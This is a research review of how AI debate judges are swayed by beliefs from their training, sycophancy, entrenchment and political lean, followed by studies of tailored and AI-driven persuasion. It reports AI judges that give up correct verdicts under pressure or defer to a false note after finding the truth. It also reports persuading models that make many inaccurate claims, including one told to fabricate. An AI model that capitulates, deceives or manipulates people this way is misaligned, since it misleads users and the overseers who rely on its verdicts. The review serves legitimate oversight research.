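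However, these examples are among the most extreme. On average, the favourable training raised scores for favourable assertions by about 1.2 points and lowered scores for strong hostile arguments by about 1.1. The starting scores were also erratic. Before the hostile training, the model gave 7 to the unsupported claim that Anvik was compassionate, although it had given 1 to the claim that he was smart.

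The training was also heavy, with 40 passes through the favourable documents and 500 through the hostile ones. So the experiment shows that an acquired belief is enough to change how a model rates arguments, but it is a poor guide to how much ordinary training changes those ratings.

### Identical speeches on the true and false sides

Zahraei and colleagues had seven models score debates about 200 claims, half of them misinformation and half harmful stereotypes. In each debate, one debater argued the true side and the other argued the false side, using speeches with the same structure. The researchers swapped the order of the speeches to check that it did not explain the results.

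On the harmful claims, Gemma-2-9b scored the true side 2.22 points higher and GPT-4o-mini 2.05 points higher. The gap was 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.36 for OLMo-3 7B, but asking OLMo to reason explicitly increased its gap to 2.86. The written reasoning was based on factual accuracy, not on how well each debater had argued. Across the study's tests of fact-checking, essay marking and debate, asking for reasoning increased the bias in 40% of conditions.

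In this test the bias favours the correct verdict. A debate judge is supposed to choose the right answer, and prior knowledge is a sensible way to choose between two equally good speeches. The models were wrong here only because the researchers had asked about the quality of the speeches.

It becomes a problem for debate when the model has learned something false, because the same bonus then goes to the dishonest debater.

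### Why familiar facts make a poor test

An experimenter who uses questions with well-known answers could easily miss that a judge confuses agreement with quality. Suppose one judge ignores the debaters and always picks the answer it learned in training. On familiar questions, that answer is right 95% of the time. A second judge weighs the arguments and is right 85% of the time, whatever it believed beforehand. A developer comparing their scores on familiar questions would choose the first judge. On contested questions where its training was right only half the time, the first judge would score 50%, while the second would still score 85% if the arguments were as good.

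Accuracy on familiar facts is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will do when its training is mistaken or out of date. The rate of beneficial reversals would be more informative. Researchers could also adapt the Anvik method by training a model on false claims about an invented company or court case, giving the debaters documents showing the truth, and counting how often the honest debater wins.

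One test of bias is not enough to choose a judge. Llama-3.1-8B hardly penalised well-written essays for reaching a harmful conclusion (0.24 points, compared with 3.40 for Gemma-2-9b). But when Zahraei and colleagues gave it authoritative documents supporting claims that its training contradicted, it overrode the documents 89% of the time, compared with 19% for OLMo. Similarly, no judge that Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* was the most accurate on all four of their datasets.

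### Larger and newer judges

Most of the models in Zahraei and colleagues' study were small or old by late 2026. DeepSeek v3.2 is much larger than the others, but its gap on harmful claims (2.51 points) was close to the highest, so size alone does not seem to remove the bias.

The best evidence of improvement comes from *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on the simpler task of marking an answer right or wrong by comparing it with an official answer. The researchers then replaced the official answer with a false one. A judge following its instructions should accept a response that matches the false answer, regardless of how it would answer the question itself.

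The table shows marking accuracy on science questions, with replacement answers drawn at random from the same dataset.

| Model judge | True official answer | False official answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The science questions produced some of the largest drops. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, whether the false answers were random or plausible.

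The judges' own beliefs explain most of the failures. When the replacement matched the judge's own mistaken answer, the judge marked about as accurately as before. Judges also did worse when the replacement was a famous person rather than an obscure one, and better on facts that change quickly. This suggests that a judge may be more responsive to debaters' arguments on a new question, about which it has learned little, than on an old controversy where its training repeated one answer many times.

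Models trained to reason did much better in this study, but asking an ordinary model to reason had mixed effects. On the science questions, reasoning reduced GPT-4o's drop in accuracy from 22.0 to 17.8 points when the false answer was plausible, but increased it from 48.7 to 66.2 points when the false answer was random and often absurd. So OLMo's result in the debate test was probably not a fluke, but it does not show that reasoning makes every judge worse.

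GPT-5's result is encouraging, but its task clearly instructed it to ignore outside knowledge. A debate judge has no such instruction and has to decide how much its knowledge should count. But *Task Matters* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 showed the steepest decline in performance when supplied text conflicted with what the model had learned, and warns that stronger models may make biased judging worse. The evidence for this warning is indirect, because the judging errors the paper examined came from GPT-4o.

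Later models can still gather good evidence and then override it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges a false note about the quality of another AI system's work. In at least two thirds of the cases where the note turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had investigated and stated the right conclusion before deferring to the note. The judges' expectation came from the note rather than from training, so a direct test of trained beliefs in judges this strong is still missing.

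### Political lean

A shared lean among model judges would matter most on political questions, since people disagree about them and developers cannot easily check the verdicts. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) showed four models from the Qwen and Llama families 5,376 debates from the website Debate.org. In one version, the model read both sides and the researchers recorded which debater it preferred.

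The models preferred left-wing debaters in 61% of their comparisons and right-wing debaters in 33%. For debaters on the radical left and radical right, the figures were 52% and 25%. The website's human voters divided wins much more evenly among these groups. The models picked the same winner as the human voters only 57% of the time.

Real debaters choose their own topics and arguments, so the left-wing ones may have argued better, or the voters may have been politically biased themselves. The researchers therefore generated arguments in which speakers with different politics defended the same position. For example, a left-wing and a right-wing speaker might both oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because it gives the state more power. Each speaker debated the model for five turns.

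By the last turn, the models accepted 68% of arguments for progressive positions and 27% of arguments for conservative ones. The speaker's politics also mattered. Among arguments for conservative positions, the models accepted 37% from left-wing speakers but only 11% from speakers on the radical right. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that left-wing speakers had an advantage of about 14 percentage points over right-wing speakers.

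None of these questions has an agreed answer, so the study cannot show how many verdicts were wrong. Human reviewers checked whether the generated arguments were comparable in quality, but a difference in quality could still explain part of the gap between speakers.

The researchers also changed the judge's political lean by changing its training text, much as Zahraei and colleagues did with Anvik. They trained copies of the same model on either political articles from Wikipedia or matching articles from Grokipedia, a rival encyclopedia whose political content is further to the right. Qwen3-8B trained on Wikipedia accepted left-wing speakers' arguments 13.1 points more often than right-wing speakers'. When trained on Grokipedia, it accepted right-wing speakers' arguments 1.2 points more often. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the left-wing advantage was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and almost nothing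 with Grokipedia. A developer could therefore change which side wins political debates by changing the judge's training text, even when the arguments stay the same.

Training on factual material does not necessarily produce a neutral judge. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) examined reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Nearly all leaned left, including those trained on datasets meant to teach truthfulness, and larger models leaned further left. But the direction depended on the topic, with the models favouring left-wing statements about climate, energy and trade unions, and right-wing statements about tax.

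A general questionnaire may be a poor guide to a judge's lean on a particular question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found the usual leftward pattern when models answered an abstract Swiss questionnaire, but not when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums. Their answers to the questionnaire did not predict their votes. Two of the models voted no on 83–94% of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. A judge like that would favour whoever defends the status quo in a debate.

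Other tests of recent judges found little bias of this kind. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7 rated pairs of answers about international conflicts for bias, and hiding the countries' names barely changed their scores. Judges may also disagree with people about what counts as neutral. Three model judges in *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored texts on a political scale, giving averages of 50 for a left-wing text, −62 for a right-wing text, and 15, somewhat to the left, for a text written to be balanced. With only one balanced text, it is hard to tell whether the judges or the text leaned left.

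Models do not seem to resemble human partisans in other ways. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments with ten models, using prompts that had pushed people towards either accuracy or their party's position. The models' opinions did not follow the human pattern, and their ratings of argument strength matched people's only moderately in one experiment and hardly at all in another. Several models declined to answer so often that the researchers excluded them from some comparisons. Remedies designed for party loyalty in people, such as having a fellow partisan deliver the argument, may therefore do little to reduce a lean that a model learned from its training text.

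## Tests of when model judges keep or abandon their first answer

A model judge that first leans toward the wrong answer can still reach the right verdict if good arguments change its answer. But a judge may also stick to its first answer too firmly (entrenchment), or drop a right answer as soon as somebody objects (capitulation).

Counting how often a judge changes its answer cannot distinguish these failures from good judgement. A judge that never changes its answer may be ignoring good evidence, or may have been right every time. To tell the difference, researchers need to record the judge's first answer and its confidence, present evidence of known quality, and compare any change in the answer or confidence with the change that evidence warrants.

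Suppose a judge is 80% sure of one of two answers, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. By Bayes' rule, the judge's confidence should fall to 63%, but it should keep its answer. A judge that stays at 80% is entrenched, and one that switches has capitulated. With two possible answers, a judge should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the judge's own confidence.

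### Challenges from users

Early research on sycophancy was about chatbots that give in to their users. According to *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025), Sharma and colleagues documented in 2023 that models changed their answers to match users' expectations. In a later experiment, accuracy always fell when users disagreed without giving a reason.

A debate judge compares two advocates and has no user to please. Kim and Khashabi tested whether this difference matters. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic, and paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model. The model's own answer was correct in about half of the pairs, and the conflicting answer was correct in the rest. In one version, the model compared both answers side by side. In others, the conflicting answer came in a follow-up message from a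 user.

The table gives averages for the eight models. In the last column, we calculate what final accuracy would be if half of the first answers were right.

| How the model received the conflicting answer | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Right at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 62% |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 61% |
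| Formal follow-up with only the answer | 16.4% | 31.7% | 58% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 61% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 59% |

The models gave up between 16% and 76% of their correct answers, but their final accuracy barely varied, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss almost all of this difference.

Seven of the eight models were more likely to accept the same full argument when a user presented it than when it appeared in a side-by-side comparison. GPT-4.1, for example, abandoned 23.5% of its correct answers when a user presented the argument and 13.4% in the comparison. Ordinary sycophancy tests may therefore overstate how easily a model would give in as a debate judge.

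The bare assertion "The answer should be C" was more persuasive than a full argument. Switching to C may not be pure capitulation, because someone who writes this may be reading from an answer key, which makes some deference reasonable. The formal version also asked the model to consider its earlier analysis, so tone alone may not explain the gap between the two.

The models responded somewhat to argument quality. In every version, they gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. When another model scored a sample of the arguments out of 25, successful rebuttals averaged 0.9 points higher than the reasoning they challenged, and unsuccessful ones 2.6 points lower.

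### Both failures in the same model

Kim and Khashabi did not measure the models' confidence, so their results do not show how much each model should have revised its view. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) put 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities to Gemma 3 12B and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers.

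They then told the model that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had chosen the same answer or the opposite one. In a third condition, they withheld the other model's answer. The other model did not exist, so the researchers could set its accuracy and its answers. In half of the conditions the model could see its own first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

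Opposing advice made the model switch answers 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 39% of the time when it was visible. Even without any advice, seeing the first answer raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points. This is entrenchment, because a model's own earlier answer is not new evidence.

The model also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule warranted, while agreeing advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way question gives no information, but the model still switched more often than not after opposing advice from such an adviser if its confidence was below 77%. When the adviser was right 70% of the time, this threshold rose to 96%, although it should have been 70%.

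These two errors can offset each other. If the average figures applied to the judge who is 80% sure, opposing advice from the 70% adviser would lower its confidence to about 37% when its first answer was hidden, and it would wrongly switch. With the answer visible, the advice would still have twice its proper effect, but the extra 21 points would raise the judge's confidence to about 67%, close to the correct 63%. A researcher who tested only the visible condition might conclude that the judge weighs evidence well.

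Seeing the first answer no longer made Gemma less likely to switch when the researchers attributed that answer to another model. It switched 33% of the time with the answer visible and 31% with it hidden. When the researchers presented a wrong answer to a very easy question as Gemma's own, Gemma usually changed it, so it was not simply copying what it saw.

GPT-4o showed both errors too. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential, but they note that sycophancy alone should also make a model overreact to agreement. They gave the models advice without arguments, so a judge that can examine an argument might react differently.

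### Entrenchment while reasoning

A model can also become entrenched without anyone challenging it. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Martingale Score*. They used a condition that Dorst applied to polarization, that a standard Bayesian cannot predict the direction of their next change of belief. The test works on questions with no known answer.

The Martingale Score is calculated from the probabilities a model expresses before and after each step of reasoning. It is the slope of a fitted line that uses the starting probability to predict the change, and it should be zero. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, which is a sign of entrenchment, and a negative score means the opposite. With a score of 0.10, a belief that starts at 80% and one that starts at 30% move about five points further apart at each step.

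When six models reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on whether a conference should accept a paper, and 0.103 on contested opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView. Encouraging critical thinking in the prompt made little difference overall.

He and colleagues also had models debate copies of themselves. On forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores for debate differed significantly from zero, but on paper reviews, 11 of the 18 were significantly positive. Debate may therefore prevent entrenchment on some questions, but not reliably.

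Because another model inferred these beliefs from the text, a model that opens cautiously and states its conclusion firmly would get a positive score even if its reasoning were sound. However, on forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions, which is some evidence that the models were making real errors.

### Several rounds of pressure

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested whether models abandon their answers over a longer exchange. They gave six models up to four rounds of messages arguing for false answers to yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hateful speech. After each round, they asked for the model's answer separately and left that question and its reply out of the conversation. GPT-4o-mini withstood the basic messages in 72% of cases on average, and Llama 3.2-3B in 3.5%. The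 models were least resistant on medical questions.

Every message supported a false claim, so a model that ignored all arguments would have scored 100%, which makes the score a poor guide for choosing a debate judge. Huang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on examples of successful persuasion, and its resistance rose to 98.6%. The trained model still answered most questions correctly, but the test did not measure whether it would accept a good correction.

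Asking the models to state their confidence lowered their average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, and raised it in the other six. Debate researchers often ask judges for their confidence, so doing this may change how a model judge behaves. The reported confidence may also be misleading. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that it depends more on the model's commitment to an answer than on whether the answer is right.

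### Questions after the verdict

A judge's decision can also change after the debate is over. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose the better of two chatbot responses and then questioned the decision. Repeating the original question changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts when the questioner argued for the rejected response, and 74% when the questioner claimed that experts disagreed with the judge.

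Most of the pairs had human preferences, and 64% of the reversals on those pairs moved away from the human choice. This suggests that most of these reversals were harmful, although the human choice is not necessarily correct.

In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which response the questioner would argue for without regard to the judge's verdict. The judges reversed 19.4% of their decisions but did not move towards the response the questioner favoured. We estimate that they abandoned about 18% of the verdicts the questioner opposed and 21% of those the questioner supported. A judge following the argument, or just obeying the questioner, would rarely abandon a verdict the questioner supported. The challenge itself may have caused the reversals.

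The 18% is also much lower than the 49% in the first test, where the questioner opposed every verdict. I would not put much weight on either exact figure. The broader, more useful result is that a judge can give the same verdict whenever researchers repeat the question and still abandon it when someone objects.

### Model judges of debates about science

Carro and colleagues showed their debates about little-known science to people and eight model judges. Some of the model judges relied on what they had learned in training. Others received a system prompt (standing instructions) that assigned them either the true or the false general belief about the topic. The table classifies the most informative results.

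| Judge | Assigned belief | Right before debate | Right after debate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | False | 13.1% | 8.1% | Entrenchment |
| GPT-5.2 | False | 16.7% | 5.6% | Entrenchment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | False | 3.5% | 20.2% | Correction |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 84.8% | 90.4% | Correction |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 85.3% | 78.9% | Possible capitulation |
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 72.3% | 47.5% | Capitulation or guessing |

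Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 91.4% to 93.4% when assigned the true belief. But it moved further towards its assigned belief whether that belief was true or false, so the improvement is weak evidence that debate helped it recognise the better argument. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern.

Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its errors, but it still gave the wrong answer in about four fifths of the debates when it had a false belief. Claude's accuracy fell slightly when it had a false belief, equivalent to a drop from 26 to 16 right answers out of 198. Its decline without an assigned belief was not statistically significant.

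Gemma's accuracy fell much more, but it ended close to the 50% expected from guessing. Gemma may have found the false arguments persuasive, or it may have been unable to follow the debates. Reversal rates would help distinguish these explanations, because a judge that ignored its first answer and guessed again would correct about half of its wrong answers and abandon about half of its right ones.

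Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude, moving it away from its assigned belief whether that belief was true or false. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one. This may be because every debate includes an argument for the judge's assigned answer, which the judge can use to justify keeping it. In a consultancy, the judge gets no such argument when the consultant argues for the other answer.

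Carro and colleagues suspect that debate works best when it gives the judge information it lacks. Most of the larger models could already answer the questions correctly when they had no assigned belief, so they had little to gain from debate.

### Personas that improved accuracy

Rahman and colleagues' results were much more favourable to model judges. They gave GPT-4o personas based on their human participants, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona and 70.1% for people. These debaters knew the judge's persona, but accuracy was almost as high (77.3%) when they did not.

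These are final accuracies, so they don't show how many judges abandoned a false first answer. The personas also did not make GPT-4o judge debates more like the people it was imitating. It agreed with the human verdicts 67.9% of the time without personas and 66.1% with them. If its mistakes were unrelated to people's, we would expect agreement of about 58% without personas and 61% with them, so the personas seem to have made its mistakes less similar to people's.

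The two studies' results probably differ mainly because the judges were assigned different kinds of belief. The false beliefs that Carro and colleagues assigned pointed directly to the wrong answers. In Rahman and colleagues' study, scepticism about COVID-19 barely predicted errors even among the human judges, so the model judges' personas probably seldom conflicted with the correct answers.

GPT-4o was a judge in both studies. On the scientific topics, its accuracy after debate was 84.8% with no assigned belief, but only 60.9% when the researchers assigned it true beliefs in half of the cases and false ones in the other half. By contrast, a persona raised its accuracy on COVID-19 claims by almost nine points.

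This explains why the personas did little damage, but not why they helped. A detailed persona may lead the model to examine the arguments more carefully. Researchers could test this by giving some judges the demographic details without the beliefs about COVID-19.

### Belief or obedience

A judge that sticks to a belief assigned by its prompt may be following instructions without holding the belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time when it had no assigned belief and 13% when it had a false one. The prompt did not erase what the model had learned, so the model may just have been playing a role.

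Carro and colleagues prompted judges to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate provided strong enough reasons. A judge could prioritize either instruction, so the difference between Claude and Gemini may reflect how they interpret instructions rather than which is more open to evidence. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

However, Claude's accuracy fell after debate and rose after consultancy, which should not have happened if it had only been following the prompt. The arguments had some effect, though a model playing the role of a believer could also respond to them.

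With three smaller models, Carro and colleagues tried another way to induce beliefs, by limiting the models' internal activity along directions associated with a true or false belief. When they used this technique, alone or with prompts, debate lowered the accuracy of judges with true beliefs by 16 to 19 points, while the accuracy of judges with false beliefs stayed about the same on average. With prompts alone, debate made both groups less accurate. The results therefore depend on the technique, as the objection predicts. But most of the loss among judges with true beliefs came from Gemma, so this is weak evidence about model judges in general.

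A better test would use mistakes the judge makes without any assigned belief. Claude got about 15% of the scientific questions wrong in that condition. Researchers could collect many such questions and count how often a debate corrects the judge. They could also train a false belief into the model, as Zahraei and colleagues did with the invented Dr Anvik. Kumaran and colleagues' main results already avoid the problem, because the model chose its own answers.

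### Which conditions produce which failure

The evidence is strongest for the effect of showing a judge its first answer, because Kumaran and colleagues varied whether that answer was visible while keeping the questions and advice the same. A judge is more likely to keep its first answer when it can see the answer and recognise it as its own. Kim and Khashabi's comparison is also good evidence that most of the models they tested give in to an argument more readily when it comes from a user than when it appears in a neutral comparison.

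Authority has less consistent effects. Claims about disagreeing experts caused the most reversals in Dutta and Moharir's experiment. But when Huang and colleagues presented the persuader as a supervisor, Mistral 7B withstood 27% of persuasion attempts on factual questions, up from 9%.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps when the judge is moderately less able than the debaters, since a much weaker judge cannot evaluate the arguments and an equally able one has little to learn, but this is still a guess. Gemma's result fits this account, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters, which were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. However, GPT-5.2, which is newer and generally more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, gained from debate when it had no assigned belief. Larger models are also not always harder to persuade. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the 72-billion-parameter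 version of Qwen 2.5 withstood the basic messages less often than the 7-billion-parameter version (32.5% against 49.3%).

Developers can already avoid some of these problems by presenting both cases side by side and not reopening the verdict. Deciding whether to hide the judge's first answer is harder. Hiding it should reduce entrenchment, but in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment the visible answer also offset the model's overreaction to disagreement. Developers would need to measure both reversal rates with the answer visible and with it hidden before choosing.

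## Experiments on arguments fitted to the judge

The debaters in the COVID-19 experiment did not know what their human judges believed. A debater that knew could choose arguments to suit those beliefs. This might help debate, by letting the honest debater overcome a judge's resistance, or harm it, by making a false answer more attractive. Most experiments on fitted arguments use political questions with no agreed answer, so they can measure how much the arguments change people's opinions but not whether they bring people closer to the truth.

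### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means defending a position by appealing to the audience's moral values instead of one's own. Stanford University's *New research shows how to make effective political arguments, Stanford sociologist says* (2015) describes six online studies, with 1,322 participants, in which Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested it. They started from earlier findings that American liberals tend to care more about harm and equality, and conservatives more about loyalty, authority and purity. In one study, an argument for same-sex marriage that described same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans persuaded conservatives more than one about fairness.

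People seldom fit their arguments to their audience unprompted. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals and conservatives to persuade people on the other side, most participants appealed to their own side's values.

Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, wrote pairs of arguments for the same position. One of their arguments for universal healthcare was that the American system is unjust, because everyone should have access to doctors and medicine, not just the rich. The other was that universal healthcare would rid the country of infectious diseases spread by uninsured people and keep it strong against its enemies. The arguments differ in substance as well as wording, because the second makes a factual claim about disease that the first does not need. An opponent would therefore have to answer them differently.

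Jansson and Strimling asked 375 Americans how far they agreed with nine positions, on a scale from −100 to 100, and asked again about a week later. Before the second round, some participants read an argument of one kind for each position, some read the other kind, and the rest read none. The table shows the average change in agreement.

| Arguments | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.5 | −3.3 |
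| Care and fairness | +5.7 | +5.6 |
| Loyalty, authority and purity | +4.5 | −5.5 |

The arguments that worked moved people by 8 or 9 points on a 200-point scale, compared with reading nothing. Conservatives responded about equally to both kinds of argument, so an advocate who knew nothing about the audience could have appealed to care and fairness every time without being less persuasive.

### Later tests of moral reframing

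*Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on climate change with 3,455 participants. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Messages fitted to a person's own top value modestly increased climate concern and support for climate policy. Messages that assumed the wrong top value backfired among moderates and conservatives, which is one reason why guessing someone's values from their politics is risky.

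Other results are less favourable. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, repeated a 2016 experiment, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, and found that appeals to conservative values did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. *Republican Pushback on Patriotism-Linked COVID-19 Vaccine Message* (2025) reports that linking vaccination to patriotism either had no effect on Republicans or, more often, made them less favourable to vaccination, except among those who had already had their booster. The backlash was stronger when the message came from a Democrat or a public health official. Perhaps people resent appeals to their values from someone who doesn't seem to share them.

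The largest test is *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, by Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, including Feinberg (2026). It tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and their effects varied little between political parties. If messages need to fit the audience's group to persuade, the effects should have varied more.

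These are mostly questions about what people should do or support. On a factual question, an appeal to the judge's values is not evidence. For example, whether a vaccine prevents infection does not depend on whether taking it is patriotic. So if such appeals work on factual questions, a dishonest debater can probably use them as easily as an honest one.

### Language models with personal data

A language model can write a different message for every reader at almost no cost. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles were more influential than untailored messages. They ran several small studies with 1,788 participants in total.

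In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned sides at random. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

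Participants who faced GPT-4 with personal data had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's side than participants who faced a person without such data. This comparison changes both the opponent and the information, so isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a statistically significant difference between the two, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* (September 2026) that this was a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 49% higher odds with the data, with a margin of error from 3% lower to 128% higher. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 with personal data could out-argue ordinary people, but it does not establish that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive. Human debaters who received the data did no better than those who did not.

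The participants were also debaters. In Little and Nunnari's second study, people's views moved towards whichever side they had to argue for, an effect that would not apply to a judge.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared fitted and generic messages more directly. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, GPT-4 argued against each participant's view on immigration or education policy. Some participants read a single generic message, and others read a single message that used their personal characteristics and political views. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation with the model, which argued directly with one group and encouraged the other to find their own reasons to change their views.

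Attitudes generally shifted by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither fitting the message nor holding a conversation clearly beat the single generic message, and encouraging people to find their own reasons often worked worst. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points, so any benefit of fitting was probably smaller than that. Argyle and colleagues caution that they tested only one kind of fitting and that harder-to-obtain information might matter more.

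### More facts, and less accurate ones

The most precise estimate of the effect of personalization comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it, and trained others on such information along with demographic details. The average effect of a conversation was about 9 percentage points. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than one point.

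The researchers also randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing was less effective than the instruction simply to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

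A later experiment supports the idea that volume matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that models persuaded people more than elite competitive debaters did, even after the debaters had been coached. When the researchers limited the model to the length and speed of human messages, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

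Two AI debaters with the same word limit would not differ in this way. A greater concern for debate is that models in the 2025 study were less accurate in the most persuasive settings. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the settings the researchers found most persuasive overall, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of these, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

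The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. These conversations had no opponent to point out mistakes. In a debate, an opponent could attack a false claim, but could not answer six or seven of them in only 100 words. Limiting the number of claims might therefore help the honest debater more than banning personal appeals.

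### Answers to a person's own reasons

Costello and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk to people about a conspiracy theory they already believed. Participants explained their reasons, and the model responded to those reasons over three turns. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), these conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 21%, and the effect was still there ten days and two months later. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) treats the result as evidence that models can have large and lasting effects on beliefs people consider important.

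A reduction of this size is impressive for such a short conversation, but it might not change a verdict. Someone who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would end at about 63 and still lean towards the conspiracy theory.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings about personalization may conflict because researchers personalize in different ways. Suppose someone distrusts a vaccine because they think its trials were too short. Their age and party reveal very little about this objection. An advocate who knows that the person values loyalty might make a patriotic appeal, but this wouldn't answer the objection. If the person states the objection, the advocate can give relevant evidence by explaining how long the trials lasted and why.

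This plausibly explains why Costello and colleagues found a larger effect than Argyle and colleagues, but the studies also differed in subject. A conspiracy theory makes factual claims that evidence can contradict, while a view on immigration depends partly on values. Velez and Liu's arguments also addressed each person's chosen issue, but had much smaller effects on certainty. To measure how much answering people's own reasons contributes, researchers would need to compare these answers with equally informative ones that ignored what the person had written.

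In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving a model the participant's written reasons in advance made it less than a point more persuasive. But participants could also state their reasons during the conversation, so models that weren't given them in advance may have learned them anyway. The same study found conversations 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. This is weak evidence that responding to people's objections helps, because longer conversations also contain more facts, and Argyle and colleagues found no benefit from conversation.

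Costello and colleagues used a model to argue against false beliefs, as an honest consultant would. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that other research has found that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

### When both advocates can fit their arguments

In a debate, both sides can adapt to the judge, and the advantage might cancel out. Whether it does depends on how fitting works.

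Suppose fitting arguments to the judge strengthens both advocates' cases by the same factor. In the earlier example, a judge was 70% sure of a false answer, the honest advocate's arguments were worth 8 to 1, and the opponent's were worth 2 to 1. If fitting raises these to 12 to 1 and 3 to 1, an unbiased judge reaches the same verdict as before. But the weight that a biased judge must give the honest advocate's arguments to avoid the false answer rises from 0.74 to 0.78. This threshold rises whenever both sides' arguments get stronger by the same factor.

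Fitting arguments to the judge might instead make the judge discount unwelcome evidence less, which is roughly what proponents of moral reframing hope for. Only the honest advocate would benefit, because the judge already gives the opponent's evidence full weight. If fitting raised the weight of the honest advocate's arguments from 0.5 to 0.8, the judge would end 47% sure of the false answer instead of 62%, and would rule correctly.

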